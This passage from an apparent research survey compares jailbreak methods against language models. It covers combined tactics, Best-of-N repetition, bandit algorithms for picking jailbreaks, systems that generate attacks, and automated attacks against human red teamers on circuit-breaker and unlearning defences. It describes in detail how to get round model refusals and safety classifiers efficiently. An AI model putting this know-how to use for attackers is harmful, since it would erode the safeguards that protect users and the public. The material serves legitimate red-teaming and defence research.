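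The 5–14% figure is a rough estimate. Bugnot and colleagues excluded about half of the pairs because too few of their prompts kept both tactics, so the success rate among the remaining pairs was about twice as high. They also counted any improvement, however small, and some may be due to chance. They calculated a pair's ASR only from prompts that kept both tactics, but used all 520 prompts for single tactics. The prompts that kept both may have been easier or harder than the rest.

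Combining a tactic with repeated attempts may do more than combining it with another tactic. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), an encoding with a 4.7% success rate in a single attempt reached 67% when paired with a search over many versions. Repetition could account for much of the increase, since 23 attempts would give a 67% chance of at least one success if each had an independent 4.7% chance.

### Ways to choose combinations

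Since most pairs fail, it matters a great deal how combinations are chosen. One source of ideas is what people already do. In the human red-teaming challenge analysed in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), most conversations used several techniques at once. WildTeaming, the system presented in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), collects such techniques from ordinary users' chats and recombines them.

The researchers started with two public collections of chat logs. From the single-message conversations that a moderation filter had flagged, they kept only the prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these prompts and identified 35 tactics. GPT-4 then labeled all 16,854 prompts, using the 35 tactics as a guide, and found 105,438 instances of tactics. Grouping similar ones left 5,688 distinct tactics. The users' prompts contained 6.26 tactics on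 average, compared with 4.64 in prompts written by PAIR.

To build an attack, WildTeaming combines a fixed tactic, which supplies a leading sentence, with others drawn at random, and asks a language model to rewrite a harmful request using them. Two classifiers then discard rewrites that have drifted off the subject or lost their harmful content. Without the fixed tactic, the attack success rate on one small model fell from 95.1% to 92.7%.

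On 159 HarmBench behaviours, WildTeaming was only slightly better than PAIR at finding one successful attack on GPT-4, with an ASR of 79.9% against 78.6%. It was much better at finding several different ones. The researchers gave each method 30 attempts per behaviour and measured how often it found one, two, three, four and five distinct successes. On GPT-4, these five rates averaged 60.1% for WildTeaming and 44.9% for PAIR. On Vicuna, AutoDAN averaged 19.4%. A method that always finds one success but never a second would average 20%, so AutoDAN was finding essentially the same attack each time.

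These results suggest that drawing from a large stock of tactics produces more varied attacks. The comparison did not include a version of WildTeaming that used one tactic at a time, so it does not show how much combining tactics contributes.

Random choice also makes no use of earlier successes, whereas *h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) describes a search that builds on them. Each attack is a short program made of text operations, such as encoding, translation, persuasive rewording or adding a persona. The search starts with a library of operations and 22 known attacks. In each round, the system gives a language model 15 example programs, and the model writes 20 new ones. The system tests each new program on five harmful requests and adds those with above-average success to the pool of examples.

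The most efficient version chose its examples with a bandit algorithm, a method for balancing the use of options that have worked against the exploration of others. For an example with success rate s in round t, the algorithm draws a score at random from this distribution:

Beta(λts, λt(1 − s))

Here λ is a constant set by the tester. The average score stays at s, but the variance is s(1 − s)/(λt + 1), which shrinks as the rounds go on. Weaker examples therefore have a reasonable chance of selection early on, before the algorithm concentrates on the most successful ones.

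The search produced 15,891 attacks, of which 2,656 had an estimated ASR of at least 40%. Each estimate came from five requests, so 40% meant two successes. Picking the best of thousands of attacks based on such small samples favours lucky ones. For example, an attack with a true ASR of 60% would succeed on all five requests about 8% of the time.

Doumbouya and colleagues therefore tested the ten best attacks for each model again on 50 requests. The highest ASR was 94% on GPT-4o, 90% on Llama 3 70B and 44% on Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 44%, 58% and 2% for the best of the starting attacks. These figures are still uncertain, because people agreed with only 72% of the automated judge's "harmful" labels in a validation sample. The Claude result may be too low, because Anthropic had noticed the experiment and added filters to the account.

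Attacks with more operations generally had higher ASRs. The search kept showing the language model successful programs to build on, so the longer programs were partly a product of selection. Adding operations at random would probably not have had the same effect, so this finding need not contradict the results for pairs.

*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes UniAttack, a system that selects at two stages. It starts with at least three existing attacks that target different defences: filters on the request, the target model's safety training, and filters on the answer. A language model condenses each attack into one sentence, called a feature. The system keeps a feature only if its attack success rate (ASR) is at least half that of the original attack.

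A language model then combines the features into a template, resolving any conflicts between them and leaving a space for the harmful request. The template must have a higher ASR than each of the original attacks in a small trial. If it still fails after five revisions, the system starts again with other material. The finished template is a single message that does not change in response to a refusal.

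UniAttack averaged an ASR of 87.17% on eight safety-trained models, using 520 requests. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet it reached 35.57%, while the best of four other attacks reached 2.11%. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3 without safety training, before and after adding several layers of defence. The defences lowered the ASR of a cipher-based attack from 92.88% to 1.34%, but UniAttack's ASR fell only from 98.07% to 59.61%. This supports the idea that a combined prompt can get past several defences that would stop a single tactic.

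The comparison with PAIR is less convincing. PAIR's ASR was only 29.04% on the Llama model with no safety training, which should have been easy to break, so the researchers may have used a weak version of PAIR. UniAttack's reported 2.81 calls per success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also incomplete. It is simply 1 divided by the ASR of 35.57%, and it omits an important part of the work, the trials needed to build the templates.

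Human judgement can also improve the selection. In addition to the 1,000 random jailbreaks, Timm and colleagues asked an experienced red teamer to assemble 500 from their 67 tactics. The table compares how many jailbreaks in each set were universal.

| Model | Random combinations | Expert's combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46.2%) |
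| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert spread the jailbreaks evenly over the 23 carriers, but repeatedly used additions that had worked well and left out weak ones. This raised the success rate without revealing a different set of weaknesses. Across five areas on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rates of the expert's jailbreaks and those of the random jailbreaks had a rank correlation of 0.93, so both kinds did best in much the same places.

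A large stock of tactics can therefore contain few that matter for a particular model. *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (2026) reports a similar pattern on GPT-5 with attacks that combine text and images. Its planning program chose a few tactics far more often than the rest, and those tactics had higher success rates. The program never chose some text tactics, and several visual tactics never succeeded.

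### Whether the answers get worse

A combined prompt can get past a model's refusals and still produce a poor answer, because the model has to decode the request, play a role or follow odd format rules while solving the problem. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured it for 28 jailbreaks, most of them from bug-bounty participants and expert red teamers. According to their catalogue, 17 of the 28 combine two or three mechanisms, such as a cipher and a persona.

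The team applied the jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology, so that they could check the answers. They tried ten ways of asking the questions with each jailbreak and used the best result, as an attacker might. Accuracy fell by an average of 33.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% on Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking effort. These losses are relative to each model's normal accuracy, so a model that normally gets 60 questions out of 100 right would get about 40 right after a 33.1% loss and about 55 after a 7.7% loss.

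Much of the difference came from decoding. Haiku 4.5 could not decode some of the ciphers that Opus 4.5 could, and in a check of the models' answers, successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (0.793). Jailbreaks without ciphers caused large losses on Haiku 4.5 but much smaller ones on the more capable models.

More elaborate jailbreaks generally reduce accuracy more. The number of tokens a jailbreak added to the prompt had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the drop in accuracy. Zhu and colleagues used length as a rough measure of complexity and did not test the same tactics separately and together, so the result does not show how much each additional tactic lowers accuracy.

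The loss also depended on the type of task. Averaged across models, it was 21.8% on the questions that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly tested recall. A preliminary test of longer tasks used a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals as an agent, and some of the jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40%. An attacker may therefore get good answers to factual questions from a strong model but much less help with a long project.

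Zhu and colleagues report that earlier tests on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku had found larger losses, of over 90% for attacks such as PAIR and TAP. The new results come from tests of one developer's models, with harmless questions in place of harmful ones. They are still good evidence against relying on jailbroken models' poor answers as a safeguard, especially as the loss was smallest on the most capable model.

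### The limits of a fixed stock

Recombining tactics can only produce attacks built from the tactics available. If every tactic fits in one message, no combination will adapt to the model's previous answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that UniAttack cannot find weaknesses that appear only over several turns. The method also discards any attack that fails when condensed into a sentence, even if the full version works.

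WildTeaming has a much larger stock of tactics, but its filters exclude some. A tactic is missing if the moderation filter never flagged a conversation that used it, or if it worked only on models other than the one used for screening. Collecting more chats would help capture rare tactics, but not those the filters consistently remove.

h4rm3l's search depended heavily on specific operations designed by people, even though its language also includes an operation that can run any code and so can, in principle, express any change to a text. With the full library of operations, the 20 best attacks on GPT-4o had an average ASR above 80% by the tenth round. With only two general operations, the average was still below 70% after 80 rounds. The search produced some encodings that were absent from its starting examples, but Doumbouya and colleagues think that similar encodings in those examples probably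 inspired the new ones.

Testers can enlarge the stock of attacks, as AutoRedTeamer does by adding attacks from newly published research, but somebody else still has to invent them. An attack from outside the stock can be much more effective. Zhu and colleagues tested their jailbreaks against the classifiers that protect three Claude models from requests for help with biological weapons. The classifiers blocked most of the jailbreaks nearly every time, and the complex ciphers that got through reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which repeatedly queries the classifier to find a string of text that gets past it, succeeded 92–100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

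## Choosing which attack to try next

A tester with several attacks and a limited query budget can repeat the strongest attack, spread attempts over several attacks to raise union coverage, or start with a mixture and shift attempts towards whichever attacks succeed.

### Repeating an attack or switching to another

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The nth attempt matters only if all the earlier ones failed, so it adds p(1 − p)^(n − 1) to that chance. This gain shrinks with every attempt, and at some point even a weaker attack would add more.

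In a hypothetical test of 100 behaviours, attack A works on 50 with probability 0.2 per try, and attack B works on 30 others with probability 0.1 per try. Neither works on the remaining 20. On average, four tries of A per behaviour break 50 × (1 − 0.8⁴) behaviours, or about 30, while two tries of each attack break 50 × (1 − 0.8²) + 30 × (1 − 0.9²), or about 24.

| Tries per behaviour | A alone | Even split | Best possible split |
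|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 24 | 30 (only A) |
| 10 | 45 | 46 | 48 (seven of A, three of B) |
| 20 | 49 | 64 | 64 (ten of each) |

Attack A breaks ten behaviours on average on its first try but only 2.6 on its seventh, while attack B breaks three on its first. A tester who knew the probabilities would therefore use A six times before trying B. Using different attacks helps once repeating the better one achieves little, but when only a few attempts are available, it takes attempts away from the better attack.

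The example also depends on B breaking behaviours that A cannot. If B's 30 behaviours were all among A's 50, splitting 20 tries evenly would break about 47 behaviours, while using all 20 on A would break 49. B would then not be worth using at any budget.

### How far repetition can go

The best-known test of sheer repetition is *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024). The researchers made small random changes to the characters of a harmful request, sent it to the model, and tried again with new changes until the model complied or they reached the limit on tries. They used 159 HarmBench requests with up to 10,000 tries each, and checked by hand the answers that their judge had marked as harmful.

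Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain wording. Best-of-N raised the attack success rate (ASR) to 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000. On GPT-4o, the ASR was 50% after 100 tries, which cost about $9 in total, and 89% after 10,000. Both models are now old, but how success grew with more tries is still useful for planning a test.

If every request had been equally hard, an ASR of 41% after 100 tries would have become more than 99% after 1,000. The actual growth was much slower, and Hughes and colleagues described it with a power law:

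−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

Here N is the number of tries, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. Fitting the curve through the two Claude figures gives a value of about 0.28 for b and an ASR of about 62% at 1,000 tries. The first 100 tries therefore raised the ASR by 41 percentage points, the next 900 by about 21, and the next 9,000 by about 16.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same data to explain the slowdown. For any one request, the chance that all N tries fail falls exponentially as N grows. But p, the chance that a single try succeeds, varies between requests, and those with a tiny p remain unbroken long after the rest. If the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), the share still unbroken after many tries is proportional to N^(−b). With a b of 0.28, halving that share takes about 12 times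 as many tries. Llama 3 8B had no such group of very hard requests. Every request broke within the budget, and the model's ASR rose faster than a power law.

A predictable curve would let testers estimate the results of a large attack from a small one. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 tries to predict the ASR at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text, but they consistently underestimated it for the models that were easiest to break. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success does not follow a clean power law, and that an apparent switch to exponential growth at large N may reflect small datasets. Any finite list of requests has a hardest one, and once N is large enough to break it fairly often, the remaining failures must fall exponentially. Forecasts far beyond the number of tries tested are therefore risky, especially with only 159 requests.

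With 500 tries on three leading models, varying the wording of a request gave an attack success rate 3.5 to 22 times that of sending the plain request equally often. But the particular alterations seem to have mattered little. When the team resent text prompts that had succeeded, they worked again only about 30% of the time. Best-of-N seems to succeed mostly by giving the model many slightly different chances to make a mistake.

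Changing the type of attack could save thousands of these tries. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, had an ASR of only 6.3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when used alone. Adding it to Best-of-N cut the tries needed for a 74% ASR from about 6,000 to 274. Switching to another model would have been less useful for finding out whether the hard requests could succeed, because requests that were hard on one model tended to be hard on most others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

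The formula for repeated tries also assumes that the tries differ. An early version of the experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth* sent an identical prompt 100 times to a model with its randomness turned off. The 100 answers were effectively one attempt, so they couldn't be used to estimate what a persistent attacker could do. The paper recommends counting the distinct answers, although a low count can also mean that a filter is returning the same refusal each time.

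### Learning from each result

In practice, testers do not know the success probabilities and must use part of the budget to estimate them. Bandit algorithms, such as the one h4rm3l uses to choose its examples, are designed for this problem. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, used them to model an attacker who has a large collection of published jailbreaks but no expertise in choosing among them.

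The team collected 70 jailbreaks and tested them on 15 open-weight models. During exploration, a bandit algorithm chose one jailbreak for each of 9,036 harmful requests, and a judge model returned a reward of 1 if the answer was harmful and 0 if it was not. The reward gave no information about how the other 69 jailbreaks would have done on that request. Trying all 70 on every exploration request would have taken 632,520 queries per model instead of 9,036. After exploration, the team measured the ASR on 1,239 other requests.

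The most successful of the bandit algorithms was Thompson sampling. It keeps two numbers for each jailbreak, α and β, which both start at 1, and repeats four steps:

1. For each jailbreak, draw a random score from the distribution Beta(α, β).
2. Use the jailbreak with the highest score.
3. If it succeeds, add 1 to its α.
4. If it fails, add 1 to its β.

A jailbreak with three successes in ten tries has the distribution Beta(4, 8), and one with 30 successes in 100 has Beta(31, 71). Their average scores are similar, at 0.33 and 0.30, but the first jailbreak's score varies about three times as much from draw to draw, so it gets more very high and very low scores. The algorithm keeps testing jailbreaks that might still turn out well and gradually stops choosing those with a long record of failure. In h4rm3l, a jailbreak's distribution narrows as the rounds go by, whereas here it narrows only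 as the algorithm tries that jailbreak.

Thompson sampling had an average ASR 37 percentage points higher than choosing jailbreaks uniformly at random. EXP3, a bandit algorithm that requires no assumptions about how rewards arise, improved on random choice by about 27 points. In a separate experiment, the exploration requests came from different subjects than the test requests, and Thompson sampling still had an average ASR of 84.6%. An algorithm that used the results of all 70 jailbreaks on every exploration request averaged 86.2%, but it needed 70 times as many queries.

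These ASRs are high partly because the test was easy. The models gave harmful answers to 44% of the requests with no jailbreak, and the best single jailbreak raised this to 73%. The case for learning which jailbreak to try is stronger on models where the usual favourites fail. On gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the jailbreak that reached 73% had an ASR of only 6%, while Thompson sampling found others that raised the ASR to 49%.

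Shukla and colleagues also compared Thompson sampling with brute force on the same budget. Their brute-force attacker tries all 70 jailbreaks on the first 129 exploration requests, then uses the most successful one for everything. The researchers deliberately ordered the requests so that the first ones favoured a poor jailbreak. With that ordering, brute force reached an ASR of 5.1% on Llama-3.1-70B, and Thompson sampling reached 67.2%. The gap shows how badly a small, unrepresentative sample can mislead a tester, but it doesn't show how brute force normally performs.

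Shuffling the requests would largely remove this problem. In a random sample of 129 requests, the measured ASR of a jailbreak with a true success rate of 70% has a standard error of about four points, so a jailbreak that works 5% of the time would almost never have a higher measured ASR. Thompson sampling's standard guarantees don't cover a hostile ordering, because they assume that each jailbreak's success rate stays fixed, while EXP3's guarantees hold for any ordering.

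A bandit can also optimise for the wrong goal when a tester wants coverage. Averaged over all 100 behaviours in the invented example, A succeeds on 10% of single tries and B on 3%. An algorithm that ignores the content of the request would settle on A and rarely use B, even on the 30 behaviours that only B can break. Shukla and colleagues tried algorithms that take the request into account, but these did worse than Thompson sampling, and they could not fully explain why. Allowing several different jailbreaks per request was more effective. With five picks based on what the algorithm had learned, the average ASR reached up to 97%.

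Exploring different attacks can lower the success rate when few attempts are allowed. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) used a bandit to choose among ten styles of attack, such as role play and emotional manipulation, with a specially trained attacker model for each. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 29.8% of requests with one try each, compared with 48.2% for Atoxia, an attacker trained in advance that does not adapt to its target. With ten tries per request, Red-Bandit succeeded on 93.3% and Atoxia on 82.4%. Any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, so these figures are probably too high.

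The benefit of choosing well also depends on the attacks available. On Llama-3.1-8B, with one try per request, replacing uniform choice with a bandit raised the ASR from 38.5% to 50.9% when an ordinary model wrote the attacks, but only from 55.8% to 58.7% with the specially trained attackers.

Ziakas and colleagues suggest that the styles a bandit chooses can reveal a model's particular weaknesses, but two of the algorithms they tested favoured different styles against the same model. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, one used historical scenarios most, for 34.7% of its attempts, while the other used uncommon dialects for 71.3% and historical scenarios for only 5.7%. Both had an ASR above 97% with ten tries. When several styles work, an algorithm may stay with one that succeeded early, so its most frequent choice is weak evidence of how the styles compare.

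Knowledge gained from attacking one model can help with another, but not always. Shukla and colleagues ran EXP3 on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and used what it had learned to attack the 27-billion-parameter version. The attack success rate (ASR) was 87%, two percentage points lower than when EXP3 explored the larger model directly. When they used results from a small Llama model to attack xAI's Grok, a closed model, the ASR was only 21%.

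### A memory and a growing collection of attacks

The bandits above chose from a fixed list of attacks, and most treated all requests alike. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can also combine attacks and add new ones. A language model chooses the next attack using a three-part memory. The first part stores earlier requests and the attacks used on them, so the system can look up similar cases. The second records each attack's success rate, cost and number of uses, and the third lists what the system has already tried on the current request. The memory also keeps success rates for sequences of attacks, which is useful because an attack that is weak alone may help another.

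A second program, the attack proposer, adds attacks to the collection. It searches an academic database for recent jailbreak papers and scores them for novelty, difference from the existing attacks and reported success. A language model then writes code for the promising methods, or for new ideas that combine their principles. The system tests each attack on part of HarmBench and revises it if its ASR is below 30%. The collection started with four attacks designed by people, and the proposer added eight more.

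To find out whether these additions helped, the team ran the system on Llama-3.1-70B with different collections:

| Attacks available | ASR |
|---|---|
| Human-designed attacks only | 75% |
| Proposed attacks only | 78% |
| Both | 82% |

The paper's text gives 86% for the combined collection, but its table, main results and tests of defences all give 82%, so the lower figure is more likely to be right. If so, the proposed attacks added seven points to the human-designed ones, not 11. The test had 240 behaviours, so chance could easily explain the three- and four-point differences in the table.

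The memory made a larger difference. On GPT-4o, the full system had an ASR of 69% with an average of 16 queries, compared with 43% and 24 queries without the memory. When the system picked attacks at random, the ASR was 12%, although PAIR, one of the attacks in the collection, reached 53% on its own. Random choice probably did so badly because the system applies attacks on top of one another, and many combinations make the prompt ineffective, as Bugnot and colleagues also found with pairs of tactics.

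Once the search was over, using one fixed combination for every request could work just as well. Zhou and colleagues took the ten best combinations from the memory and tested each on Llama-3.1-70B. The best, which combined an expert's jailbreak with a visual disguise for sensitive words, had an ASR of 83%, about the same as the full system. This figure may be slightly high, because the team picked the combination for its success on the same benchmark. Still, on this model the memory seems to have been useful mainly for finding one strong combination, and matching attacks to individual requests may have added little.

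AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds its own library of strategies, had a higher ASR than AutoRedTeamer on GPT-4o (76% versus 69%). But it needed about 60,000 queries to build that library, while adding attacks to AutoRedTeamer took 82. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AutoRedTeamer's ASR was 28%, twice that of the next best method. Best-of-N had reached 41% on the same model with 100 tries, but on a different set of requests and with many more queries.

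### Several attackers in one model

Running several attack programs takes time, and some need hundreds of queries to find one working prompt. In *KDA*, Liang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this through distillation, training a single model to imitate the output of three attacks, AutoDAN, PAIR and GPTFuzzer. They ran the three attacks against four target models and kept 600 successful prompts. GPT-4o wrote another 200 in a mixture of the three styles. The researchers then fine-tuned Vicuna-13B, an open model, on 80% of the 800 prompts, each labeled with its style.

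The resulting attacker, KDA, writes a new prompt for any harmful request in whichever style the tester selects, so choosing an attack becomes a matter of choosing a style label. The team compared picking styles uniformly with weighting them by their successes, either in the training data or during the attack. The two weighted methods were the best or close to the best on the models tested, while no single style was reliable on all of them.

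With 30 queries for each of 50 behaviours, KDA had an ASR of 84% on Llama 2 7B. Its three teachers, AutoDAN, PAIR and GPTFuzzer, had ASRs of 16%, 22% and 38%. Together they broke at most 76% of the behaviours, so KDA broke at least four that none of them did. Four is a small number, and another run might have given a different result, but KDA was clearly far better than any single teacher. It also took about 37 seconds per success, compared with more than six minutes for the fastest teacher.

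KDA's prompts were also more varied on this model. The team used a topic classifier to count the distinct topics in each method's prompts. KDA had 53.3 topics per 100 prompts, while GPTFuzzer, the most varied teacher, had 36.2. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, PAIR and KDA were about level, with 57.5 and 55.7 respectively. KDA's styles also differed in the topics they produced, which supports the idea that mixing styles explores more of the possible inputs.

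The distilled attacker did less well on stronger targets. With up to 120 queries per behaviour on HarmBench, its ASR was 4.5% on Claude 2.1 and 64.0% on GPT-4 Turbo, below the 81.9% that HarmBench reports for a version of TAP. Training only on successful prompts also gives the attacker few examples for targets on which its teacher rarely succeeds. PAIR had few successes on Llama 2 7B, the only model on which KDA's imitation of PAIR failed to match the original.

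## Six combined attacks compared with expert red teamers

The ensembles described so far were mostly compared with other automated attacks. In August 2024, Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI and the University of California, Berkeley, compared one with people in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They tested six automated attacks and a team of experienced red teamers on the same harmful requests and the same defended models. On every model that both attacked, the red teamers succeeded on more requests than the six automated attacks combined, and on one model they succeeded on more than seven times as many.

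### The four defences

Each defence is Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with further safety training. Li and colleagues left out defences trained against one particular attack and added no filters.

Representation Rerouting (RR) belongs to a family of defences called circuit breakers. It changes the model so that harmful text no longer produces the internal activity it used to produce. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained the model on two sets of text, one harmful and one harmless. Let h be the list of numbers that represents a text inside the original model, and h′ the matching list in the model under training. The training minimises this sum, with the first term calculated on harmful text and the second on harmless text:

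a × max(0, cos(h, h′)) + b × ‖h − h′‖

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the representation of harmful text away from its old direction, and the second keeps harmless text close to where it was. The weight shifts from a to b during training. A model trained this way often produces gibberish when it starts to write something harmful. Zou and colleagues reported that RR cut Llama 3's ASR, averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack, from 38.1% to 3.8%, but they limited their claim to single-turn conversations.

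CYGNET is a closed model from the company Gray Swan AI that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling internal representations.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) also works on the model's internal representations. An algorithm searches for small changes to them that make a harmful answer more likely, and the model learns to refuse despite those changes. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) expected this to remove harmful behaviour more thoroughly than training on altered prompts, because internal representations are more abstract than text. On Llama 3 8B, their method cut the ASR of GCG from 19.7% to 0.9% and of PAIR from 8.9% to 3.3%, though the team still found some jailbreaks by hand.

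DERTA (decoupled refusal training) teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. Ordinary safety training mostly teaches it to refuse at the start. When Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, 2024) attacked Llama 3 8B Instruct, 478 of its 480 refusals came within the first five tokens. They therefore trained models on harmful answers that break off at a random point and continue with a refusal. A second part of the training rewards the model for switching to a refusal at every position in the harmful answer.

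### Six programs and a team of people

The red teamers and the automated attacks both targeted 240 HarmBench behaviours, which cover every subject in the benchmark except copyright. The six automated attacks were GCG, AutoPrompt, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, PAIR and Zero-Shot, in which a language model writes attack prompts without examples. They ran at HarmBench's default settings and had to jailbreak the model in a single message. GCG and AutoPrompt had access to the models' weights and gradients, but the red teamers did not.

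A behaviour counted as broken if any of the six attacks worked. The resulting attack success rate is an upper bound only for these six attacks at these settings, although Li and colleagues call it an upper bound for automated attacks.

Most of the red teamers had tested at least three leading language models before release. All were native English speakers with a university degree, and a minority had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity. At least six people attacked each defence. They used a chat window, where they could send as many messages as they liked and choose among three levels of randomness. They could not edit the model's earlier answers or write the opening of its next one.

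One red teamer had up to 30 minutes to get the model to produce a harmful behaviour. If the attempt was only partly successful, a second red teamer started over without seeing it. A reviewer then checked each full success against HarmBench's criteria. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red teamer tried, and a second reviewer judged the result. A jailbreak counted only if GPT-4o, in a final check, also classified it as harmful.

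For the automated attacks, Li and colleagues reversed this order. GPT-4o checked the answers first, and people reviewed the ones it flagged. The team had found that GPT-4o often flagged answers that were incomplete or unrelated to the request. It seemed to miss few real successes, since people found none among 100 answers it had judged harmless. That sample is small, but even a miss rate of 3%, about the highest plausible given that result, would add only about 42 successes on RR, where the human red teamers broke 104 more behaviours than the ensemble.

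The checks probably made the gap between the human red teamers and the programs look smaller than it was. GPT-4o rejected between 6% and 12% of the human jailbreaks that reviewers had approved. Without this filter, the human ASRs would have been about 58% on RR, 85% on LAT and 93% on DERTA. The programs' published ASRs may also be too high, because they may include answers that reviewers later rejected. Converted back into numbers of behaviours, the ASRs of the six attacks on the three open models add up to exactly 464 successes, the same as the number of answers that GPT-4o flagged before human review.

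### Results on the three open defences

The table shows the share of the 240 behaviours that each attack broke. The "union if independent" is the combined ASR that the six separate ASRs would give if the attacks failed independently.

| Attacker | RR | LAT | DERTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 5.4% | 5.8% | 29.6% |
| GCG | 2.9% | 2.9% | 35.0% |
| Zero-Shot | 1.7% | 3.8% | 16.2% |
| AutoPrompt | 1.2% | 0.0% | 23.8% |
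| GPTFuzzer | 0.8% | 0.0% | 34.2% |
| AutoDAN | 0.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% |
| Union if independent | 11.9% | 12.0% | 86.5% |
| Measured union | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% |
| People | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The ensemble failed for different reasons on different models. On RR and LAT, all six attacks were weak. Their ASRs add up to about 12.5% on each model, so their combined ASR could not have exceeded that even if no two attacks had broken the same behaviour. More variety among attacks this weak would have done little to close a gap of 43 or 65 points.

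On DERTA, the six attacks' ASRs add up to 168%, so in principle they could have covered the whole list, but they broke many of the same behaviours. If they had failed independently, about 33 behaviours would have survived all six attacks, but 76 did. Independent failures would have given a combined ASR of 86.5%, close to the human red teamers' 87.9%, so overlap can account for almost the entire gap on this model. The attacks tended to fail together even though they work in quite different ways, so a tester who judges an ensemble's coverage by its number of attack families can easily overestimate it.

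Combining attacks was still worthwhile on DERTA, where the union's ASR was nearly twice that of the best single attack. It added only about three points to PAIR's result on RR and about four on LAT.

The automated results also poorly predicted how the defences would compare against people. RR and LAT looked almost equally strong against the ensemble, which broke 20 behaviours on RR and 24 on LAT, but people broke 124 on RR and 181 on LAT. Results also differed by subject, and harassment and bullying were among the subjects that were harder for the automated attacks than for people.

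Successful human attacks took 13.9 minutes on average on RR, 17.3 on LAT and 12.6 on DERTA. RR was by far the hardest of the three to break, yet successful attacks on it took less time than those on LAT. The averages exclude failed attempts, so they are a poor measure of the total work an attacker must do against a defence.

### CYGNET

The human red teamers broke 70.4% of the behaviours on CYGNET, compared with a published 0% for automated attacks. This gap is less reliable than the others because Li and colleagues ran no automated attacks on CYGNET. They took the 0% from Zou and colleagues, who used the same HarmBench behaviours but possibly a different system prompt. Those tests included only three of the ensemble's six attacks (AutoDAN, GCG and PAIR), along with others such as a version of TAP.

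The human ASR also depends on when a conversation is treated as over. On CYGNET's public website, the circuit breaker closes the chat as soon as it detects harmful content, but the red teamers used an API that let them continue. Li and colleagues counted only the 169 behaviours jailbroken before the circuit breaker went off. Including another 17 that were jailbroken afterwards would raise the ASR to 77.5%.

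A developer who chose between RR and CYGNET by their automated test results would have picked CYGNET, which human red teamers broke more often. In Zou and colleagues' tests, PAIR broke 7.5% of behaviours on RR and GCG broke 2.5%, while neither broke any on CYGNET. The human red teamers broke 45 more behaviours on CYGNET than on RR.

The reversal may be partly due to how the test was run. Li and colleagues note that the red teamers varied in skill and experience and that the group changed over time, so a different mix of people may have attacked each model. The two defences also behaved differently in conversation. Red teamers commented that one gibberish answer from RR spoiled the rest of a chat, while CYGNET could recover. Still, a difference of 45 behaviours out of 240 is large enough to be a reason not to rank defences by automated attacks alone.

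### Recovering unlearned knowledge

Li and colleagues also tested RMU, a defence that uses machine unlearning, which is training that tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. If the removal works, a jailbreak should not be able to extract that knowledge.

The team rewrote 43 biosecurity questions from a multiple-choice test as open questions. The red teamers had no technical training in the subject and found 30 minutes too short, so they chose which questions to work on and took as long as they wanted. The experiment ended after a total of 240 hours of work, an average of more than five and a half hours per question. People graded all the answers.

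The human red teamers' ASR was 25.6 percentage points higher than the six-attack ensemble's and 39.6 points higher than the best single attack's. With 43 questions, those gaps are 11 and 17 questions. The ensemble therefore recovered answers to about six more questions than the best single attack did, a larger gain in percentage points than on RR or LAT.

People still succeeded on a smaller share of questions against the unlearned model than against any of the HarmBench defences, despite having more time. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers may need expertise in the subject to recover such technical knowledge. The two experiments used different questions, time limits and grading, so their ASRs are not comparable. The gap of 11 questions is good evidence that the six attacks missed knowledge the model still had, but it comes from a small test in which people had a lot of time.

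### The MHJ dataset

The team collected successful human attacks in a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ). It contains 537 conversations with 2,912 prompts, or about 5.4 prompts per conversation. Each entry records the randomness setting, how long the attack took and the red teamer's comments on its design.

Each conversation also has one of seven tactic labels:

- a direct request
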